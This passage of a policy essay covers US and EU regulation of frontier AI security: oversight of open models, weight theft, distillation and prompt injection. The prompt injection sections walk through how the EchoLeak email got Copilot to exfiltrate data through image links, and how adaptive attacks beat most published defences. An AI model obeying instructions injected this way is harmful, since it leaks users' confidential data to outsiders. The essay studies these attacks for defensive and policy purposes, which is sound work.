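The review framework that officials showed to companies in August covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This is backwards, because review before release matters more for open models. The government can have a closed model switched off after release, as it did in June, but nobody can switch off an open model once its developer has published the weights. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

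An extension would help with American developers but not with Chinese ones. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Gottheimer has proposed a separate bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off federal systems. That might protect the government's networks, but it would not stop a criminal from using such a model to attack a hospital.

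Open models also raise doubts about how much a thief gains by stealing model weights. Uren reports that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, combined older commercial and open-weight models with software that directed their work, and rediscovered bugs that Mythos had found. Uren concludes that an expert with an old model may not be far behind a novice with a new one. This weakens the national security argument, because foreign intelligence services have plenty of experts and so may gain less from stealing a new model.

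The objection weakens the position but doesn't refute it. Older models found some of the same bugs, but that doesn't show they could find all of them, or find them as fast. An intelligence service that could run thousands of copies of a stronger model would save its experts' time for the hardest targets. A few months' delay also helps defenders if they use it to repair their software, as Mozilla did. But the value of the delay depends on how quickly other companies make repairs, and Uren wants the government to measure that before it restricts access to new models.

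### Companies and foreign staff who cannot plan

Even before June, the government seemed to treat AI companies inconsistently. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, according to press reports that Uren cites. It did not object to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was open to all customers, although the UK's AI Security Institute found that it might be better than Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. Opposing the more cautious release gives other developers less reason to be cautious.

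The August framework did little to help companies predict what would happen to them. A start-up, for example, can't plan for a 30-day review if it doesn't know whether its model will need one. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish the framework, and that most of the industry did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

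Foreign staff had the least warning. An engineer on a work visa could go home on Friday afternoon and by evening lose access to the model she had helped build. If she worked on its safeguards, the order would also have stopped her from fixing the weakness that prompted it. Some control over staff access is reasonable when foreign intelligence services recruit insiders, but nationality is a crude guide to who might steal the weights. A security officer would learn more from a background check covering debts and foreign contacts, which could also apply to citizens.

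Supporters of the government's approach reply that it sometimes has to act before it can explain. If officials believe hundreds of millions of people can reach a dangerous capability, they can't spend a year writing a rule. Officials also have a good reason to keep their tests classified, because a published threshold would show an adversary what the United States can detect. These are reasons for quick decisions and secret tests, but not for leaving Anthropic to learn the basis of the order from a conversation and a report it had tracked down. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

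### Whether weights are speech

A licensing system for weights could also conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publishing. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s the government required export licences for it, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish a program he had written. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights fit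 this reasoning less well because people can't understand ideas by reading billions of numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court could treat that as scientific communication.

Treating model weights as a national security matter doesn't settle how to regulate them either. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. The case suggests that a court may accept a restraint on publishing something close to a weapon design, but that the restraint has little point once the same knowledge is available elsewhere.

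Vagle would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time and, to forbid a film, must promptly go to court and prove its case. Lutnick's licence requirement would have failed that test because it applied "until further notice". A law that let the Commerce Department suspend a model for two weeks, then required it to persuade a judge to extend the suspension, would protect publishers and address much of the complaint about unpredictability.

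The speech objection applies to restrictions on publishing weights and perhaps on using them, but hardly at all to rules for preventing theft. A law that requires a developer to encrypt its secret weights and limit who can read them leaves the developer free to publish whatever it likes, and a thief has no right to publish the weights on its behalf. Supporters of national security control therefore have a much stronger legal case for security requirements than for licensing.

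### Controlling transfer without requiring protection

Export law is a poor tool for making companies secure their model weights. It forbids a company to send a controlled item to certain people without permission. A company that sends nothing abroad and employs no foreigners can comply while keeping its weights on a badly defended server, and a foreign intelligence service that breaks in will ignore the licence requirement. During the 18 days of the Anthropic controls, the order kept paying customers away from the models, but the licence requirement did not make the weights harder to steal.

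A licence can carry conditions, however. The Diffusion Framework tied some of its permissions for foreign data centres to standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff. The Commerce Department could similarly require a developer to show how it protects its weights before it gets a licence to share them with a subsidiary in London. But the conditions would apply only to companies that wanted to send weights abroad, so a developer that kept every copy in Texas would not have to meet them.

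The government's rules for contractors with classified information fit the argument for national security control better, because they require protection wherever the information is. They would be hard to apply to a frontier developer. Clearances take months, many AI researchers are foreign nationals who could not easily get one, and a company with a commercial service can't move all its work into sealed rooms. A law could limit the rules to the few servers and employees with direct access to the weights of the most dangerous models. This security duty would depend on a model's capability, much like the AI-specific duties in Europe, but it would draw on the NSA's knowledge of foreign attackers.

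## Does weight theft, including by insiders, need more than ordinary security?

Under US law, a trade secret is information that is worth money because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Model weights fit this definition, as do a drug maker's unpublished formulas and a chip maker's designs. If weights are just another trade secret, a developer needs a good security programme, and the general laws that require one are enough.

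Two features of weights count against this view. A thief with the weights can rent computers and start using the model almost at once, while a rival who steals a chip design still needs engineers and a factory. Ordinary trade secret theft mainly harms the owner, but a stolen model can also harm outsiders because access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards", as Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI research arm, points out.

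Neither feature proves that the defences must differ, since the same lock can guard cash or a deadly virus. The main question is whether a developer with the security of a well-run company would still have gaps, and which attackers could exploit them.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights is still the usual starting point. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains the method in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

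The routes to stealing model weights fall into nine categories. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists the first two as running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials, such as passwords. Others include attacks through suppliers, physical access to the machines, and bribing or pressuring staff. A bank's security team would recognise most of these routes, and only a few are specific to AI, such as rebuilding a model from its answers.

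RAND set its five security levels as follows:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' cyber agencies, in standard operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in operations of the highest priority | Up to $1 billion |

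The step from level 4 to level 5 is large because a level 5 attacker can spend a hundred times as much. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety policy, quotes RAND's finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the method to the research ideas behind a model, such as a better way to train it. RAND found that these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. The study has 44 attack routes and its own five levels. For the lower levels, the measures RAND found necessary closely match good industry practice, which most frontier developers might already follow. That supports the case for general cybersecurity law, at least against weaker attackers.

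### What developers say about their own security

Leading developers use RAND's scale more to describe what they should achieve than what they have achieved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 8, recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic does not promise to reach level 4 unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

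In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic set a less exact goal for its models at the time, saying it hoped it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Nobody outside the company can tell whether "most attackers" includes any foreign intelligence service. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable, but it leaves customers and lawmakers with little to check.

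The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that offensive hacking isn't one of the policy's four threat models, even though hacking ability accounts for many of the changes in the company's August report, including some in an appendix on weight security. So the ability that most worried the US government in June has no security threshold of its own.

Google has chosen a lower target but states it more clearly. Its current policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, was published in April 2026. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that Google now recommends "Security Level 2+" against misuse. This is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, and it is close to the minimum security goal in the EU's Code of Practice. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework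 adds manipulation protection* reports that an earlier version reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

OpenAI describes its security in more general terms. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports spokesperson Elana Widmann as saying that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Her statement doesn't specify how much money or skill an attacker would need to defeat that protection. The review of Google's framework criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability, and the same is true of the other two companies' security claims.

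### The size of the file as a defence

Capping the speed of outgoing traffic protects weights much better than it protects most secrets, because the weight file is so large. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out of a data centre at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

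| File | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a tenth | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Customer database, 1 gigabyte | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |

The cap gives the developer three months to notice that someone is copying the weights, but it hardly protects the database, since a thief could take all of it in an afternoon. Security researchers call this kind of cap egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method of attack they used.

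Most companies couldn't work under such a cap, because their staff and customers constantly send and receive large files. A language model mainly sends out text, which takes up little data. At about four bytes per token, one megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. A popular chatbot has far more users than that, so its developer would need a higher cap, more sites or better compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains that text compresses more easily than weights, so a developer can shrink its legitimate traffic and lower the cap. The paper also suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The strongest would give only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the user.

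*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model by multiple orders of magnitude. Even without compression, if ten data centres hold the weights and each has its own one-megabit cap, a thief inside all ten could finish in nine days by taking a tenth of the file from each. So the developer has to count outgoing traffic across all sites together and keep few copies of the weights.

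The cap also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized terabyte drive, and it does not constrain an administrator who can switch it off. Guards, locked server cages and a rule that two people must approve any change to the cap would address these cases, and all are ordinary security measures.

Egress limiting therefore shows that weights differ from other trade secrets, but not that they need a separate law. NIS2 doesn't mention a cap on outbound data, but a European authority that knew about this option could reasonably treat it as an appropriate measure under Article 21 for a company that holds a very large and dangerous file.

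### What insiders have taken

The best-known insiders at AI companies have not been shown to have taken weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents concerned AI chip technology, and prosecutors said he wanted them for a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which US law defines as stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

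The judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood. On September 1, Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The remaining case was one of ordinary commercial theft, and the sentence might not deter an engineer whom a rival had offered millions.

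Elon Musk's company xAI used civil law instead. In August 2025 it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. A month later it sued OpenAI too, alleging that confidential information, including source code, had been taken. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second suit for good on June 15, 2026, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so, Reuters reported in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling did not decide the claim against Li, but it shows how hard it is to prove that a rival received a secret that one person took.

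The third case still consists of allegations. On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI found it about two days after it was installed. AsiaOne reported that a court filing also alleges Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to the same story, a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him and hoped to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia.

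Prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee, accused of placing a recording device, under the law against intercepting conversations, which doesn't require them to prove that the recordings held trade secrets. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

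A cap on outgoing data would not have helped in any of these cases, because documents, code and conversations are small. Ordinary measures would have been more useful, such as restricting access to documents, watching for bulk downloads and putting a camera in the conference room, which had none. But court cases are a poor sample of the threat, because they involve people whom a company noticed and could identify. An intelligence service that had quietly copied a model's weights would probably not appear among them.

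### Vetting at AI labs, banks and defence contractors

AI companies have started to treat their own staff as a possible route for espionage by foreign states. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to separate parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI lab. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and warned that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

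These are the companies' own choices, which they can relax. Banks have less freedom. Under US law, people with certain convictions for dishonesty can't work at an insured bank unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation consents. In Britain, financial firms must certify every year that staff in roles that could cause significant harm are fit for the job. Banks also commonly make employees in sensitive posts take two weeks' leave in a row, so that a colleague handles their work and may notice a fraud.

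Defence vetting goes further, and the government decides who passes. An American who applies for a top secret clearance must list ten years of addresses and jobs, and answer questions about debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers. If the clearance is granted, the government continues to monitor the holder's criminal and financial records, and the holder must report certain foreign contacts.

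The banking model deals mainly with dishonest employees, while an AI lab also has to worry about an honest engineer whom a foreign state later recruits or threatens. Defence rules suit the second danger better because their checks continue after hiring. Having to report approaches from foreign officials would be a fairly light burden, and a lab could require it of everyone with access to the weights, whatever their nationality. European law only partly addresses this danger. NIS2 requires staff security in general terms, and signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to carry out background checks.

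Vetting matters less if no individual can do much damage. AsiaOne reported that anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store doesn't hold the weights. A source told Reuters that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security infrastructure. That is a large commitment, but it also suggests that much remained to be done.

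For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that would hold even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Background checks could not guarantee that, so the company would have to divide up access so that nobody could copy the weights or remove a safeguard alone, as banks do when they require two people to release a large payment. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and by its own models.

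### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account could have looked like it belonged to an ordinary busy customer. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

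An egress limit offers little protection here. At 4,000 bytes each, 16 million answers would total 64 gigabytes, about a sixteenth of the terabyte file, and all of it would leave through the normal service. The resulting model is not a copy and usually falls short of the original, and its maker still has to pay for training. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so abilities extracted this way can end up in a file that anyone can download.

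Distillation is hard to fit under existing law because nobody breaks in. Anthropic says the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, so it has a claim for breach of contract, though enforcing it against a company in China would be difficult. A trade secret claim is less certain because the developer itself sends out the answers. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using software to harvest a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could still be an improper way to obtain a trade secret. A developer could argue by analogy that 16 million answers together reveal a trade secret, even if no single answer is secret.

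NIS2 would probably not treat such a campaign as an incident, because each answer went to the account that requested it and the service kept working. The Code of Practice's security goal covers model weights but not the model's answers. The June 2026 export order covered foreigners' use of Anthropic's models, but a ban on foreign customers has little effect on those who lie about who they are. Among the technical standards, the closest match is the British code's voluntary advice to limit what an attacker can learn through queries.

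A duty to check the identity of heavy users, like the one banks have for their customers, would address the false accounts more directly. It would also burden honest customers, and Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate technique. The case for such checks is stronger when a model's answers could pass on a dangerous ability than when a rival only wants a cheaper chatbot.

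### Which attackers ordinary security can stop

The case for ordinary security is strong up to about level 3 on RAND's scale. The measures that stop criminals and most insiders are well known, an inspector can check them, and a general law such as NIS2 can require them if it covers the developer. Even the controls that suit weights best, such as keeping few copies and capping outgoing data, extend normal practice, and a regulator could add them to existing rules.

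How much a foreign state will spend to steal a model, however, depends on what the model can do. An intelligence service might commit $1 billion to stealing a model that could automate weapons research, but none would spend that much on one that only translates contracts. To judge whether level 3 is enough, a regulator therefore needs both the model's test results, which Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires, and the government's intelligence about attackers.

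Competition between developers makes a common rule more important at these higher levels. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. Anthropic refuses to commit to level 4 on its own for much the same reason. It writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. Anthropic has an interest in binding its rivals, but its argument would also hold for a company that wanted to spend more on security and feared losing its lead.

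Timing may be the hardest problem. Anthropic considered it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for broadly strengthening its security was July 1, 2027. It also doubted that isolated networks, which would cut the most sensitive work off from the internet, were feasible within one or two years. If a law required level 4 from the day a model could automate research, a developer might have to delay the model until its security reached that level. A law that let the developer continue while it improved its security would leave the weights exposed just as they became most valuable to a foreign state.

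## Can prompt injection be treated as an ordinary software flaw?

If an inspector objects to a shared password at the Paris lab, the lab can replace it the same day, and the inspector can come back and check. Much of cybersecurity law is written for flaws like this, which the maker can repair once someone finds them, leaving only people who neglect the update at risk. If prompt injection is such a flaw, the existing rules on software flaws can cover it. But if every model that reads text from strangers remains open to attack, no company can comply with a duty to remove the flaw, and the law has to require something else.

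### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

In December 2025 David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that has been around for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language websites use to send commands to their databases. When a visitor types a name into a search box, a badly written site pastes it straight into a command. An attacker can type SQL instead, and the database will run it, which may let the attacker copy every customer record.

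Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a value to look up and never runs it as a command, however the attacker words it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

A language model has no such blank. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from everything before it. The developer of the recruiter's tool can put markers around each CV and instruct the model to treat the text between them as data, but the markers and the instruction are part of the same sequence. Training can make the model much more likely to follow them, but some wording may still make the model ignore them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully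 fixed the way SQL injection can be.

David C thinks another old idea, the confused deputy, fits better. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. For instance, a billing program that can write to any folder might overwrite the company's accounts because a user named that file as the place to save a receipt. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the user's own permissions first. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because nothing inside it makes such a check reliably.

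He therefore advises limiting the consequences. Ordinary code, not another model, should restrict what the system can do. The developer should also keep logs and watch for failed attempts, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

### What the EchoLeak fix closed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack and uses Aim's name for it.

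The email looked like normal business correspondence, but it contained instructions meant for the assistant. The attack began only when the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email as material for its answer. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its rule for removing outside links and its list of sites from which images could load.

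The response was conventional. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The public learned of it in June. The flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711 in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

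The fix closed this route for data to leave the company. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping certain links and images from incoming mail and gave customers ways to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers. But Copilot's model still could not reliably distinguish a colleague's request from a stranger's instructions.

Security teams can find and repair individual routes for prompt injection in the usual way, but similar cases before and after EchoLeak suggest they should expect to keep doing it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack also started with an email and ended with data hidden in a link, although the employee had to click on it. Six months after the fix, Aim had EchoLeak, a version that needed no click. In June 2025 researchers reported Shadowleak, a related attack that worked on ChatGPT's Deep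 Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The data left from the agent's servers, so a customer's security monitoring might not have detected it. That flaw was fixed by early August.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have also tried to make the model itself more resistant to attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences, some against prompt injections and some against jailbreaks. The research team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all need working defences.

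Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their inventors had usually tested them against a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks that weren't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to the defence. In their automated attacks, a program wrote a hostile text, scored the defended system's response and revised the text, over many rounds. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

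| Type of defence | How it works | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request after the outside text, or add a protective instruction | More than 95% of the time, for all three defences |
| Training | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100%, for all three |
| Filtering | Use a second model to screen for attacks | More than 90% for three defences, 71% for the fourth |
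| Secret checks | Run a hidden test of whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | Every time for one defence; 76% for the other, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

One of the training defences had let through only 2% of a standard set of attacks, but adaptive attacks beat it 96% of the time. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

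Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a routine step in fulfilling the user's request, for example by citing a company policy that a certain file must be deleted whenever someone moves a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch such texts would also block a lot of legitimate business mail.

The experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and in the filtering tests the attacking program could see how confident the filter was, which a real outsider often can't. They also accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. So although the results are poor evidence of how often criminals succeed, they strongly support the conclusion that a low attack success rate on a fixed test reveals little about how well a defence would withstand a determined attacker.

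### Attack rates in 2026

Newer models resist known attacks much better. In results OpenAI published on October 7, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the hostile text comes from outside material (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). About one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in an earlier model, which rarely failed when the attack came through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content.

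Independent tests also show progress and remaining gaps. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, imitates long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which according to PromptArmor had withstood every other known benchmark. A model with a perfect score on existing tests therefore still seems likely to fail a better one.

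The rate also depends on the agent's job and on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February for Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

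An attacker can send 100 emails for almost nothing, so an attack that rarely works can still succeed through repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate, the chance over 100 attempts is about 63%. At GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87% on indirect attacks, it is about 95%.

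Real attempts aren't fully independent, as Anthropic's figures show. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give an attacker a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but reaching that level took about 200. Some tasks evidently resisted almost every attempt, so the formula overstates how much repeated attempts help against a single target.

Across many targets, however, the lack of independence helps the attacker. A text that fools one company's assistant will probably fool the same assistant at a thousand other companies. The attacker can also practise on their own account and send victims only the version that works, so those companies would not see the failed attempts that David C advises them to watch for. Neither practice nor repeated attempts would help against a properly repaired SQL flaw.

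### Restricting the agent and what it costs

The alternative is to design the system so that a successful injection can't do much harm. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL, which divides the work between two models and places ordinary software between them.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Thursday's agenda to the address in Maria's latest email. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the agenda. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the company's contracts, they aren't forwarded, because the program has no such step and the second model can't add one.

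The attacker could still try to plant a false address, so the software records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to check each action against rules. One rule might prevent the assistant from sending an internal document to an address it found in an outsider's email, unless the user agrees. The software applies the rule the same way every time, regardless of the email's wording.

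This protection makes the agent less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It is least suited to requests such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the plan depends on what the emails contain. Someone also has to write the rules, and if users get too many approval requests, they will probably start approving everything.

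David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed. An assistant that had just opened a stranger's email could then no longer read internal files. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also block legitimate requests. An employee might ask what a customer wrote about a late delivery and what the contract says about delays, and the assistant would need both the customer's email and the internal contract to answer. Reddy and Gujral likewise acknowledge that keeping outside mail away from Copilot makes it miss relevant information.

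### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the general law that deals most directly with software flaws. It applies to "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software sold in the EU. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the law's aim as security throughout a product's life. Manufacturers must assess the risks, build in suitable protection and handle vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product. The maximum fine for breaching the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

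The most important rule here, from the European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, is that manufacturers must place products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". It takes effect on December 11, 2027, along with most of the act.

The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours (TechInformed, 2026), followed by a fuller notification. It must also report severe security incidents. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. EchoLeak would not have qualified, because researchers found it first and nobody is known to have used it against a customer.

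The act covers hosted services only in part. It treats processing on remote servers as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Copilot's servers would probably qualify where Copilot is a function of an email program that the customer installs. A chatbot that people use only through a website is a service, not a product, and falls under NIS2 if it counts as cloud computing. If a small firm sells an email app that sends each message to another company's model, the act probably does not treat the model as part of the app, although the firm still has to consider the risk the model brings. The same weakness in the same model can therefore fall under different laws depending on how the model reaches the customer.

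On July 27, 2026, the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the act, including examples of remote data processing. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the authorities are expected to consult it so that they interpret the act consistently. According to the law firm Freshfields, neither the guidance nor the Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI, published earlier that month, creates new legal duties.

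### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act names adversarial inputs, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden line in a CV is such an input, and software that screens job applicants is high-risk, so the company that makes the recruiter's tool has to guard against it. Jailbreaks fit less well, because a system's own user isn't obviously an unauthorised third party.

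Article 15 also allows for the possibility that no one can eliminate the problem. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. A company could comply by catching most hostile CVs and limiting the effect of the rest, which is close to what David C recommends.

The duty was to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment separate from the proposed changes to incident reporting, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

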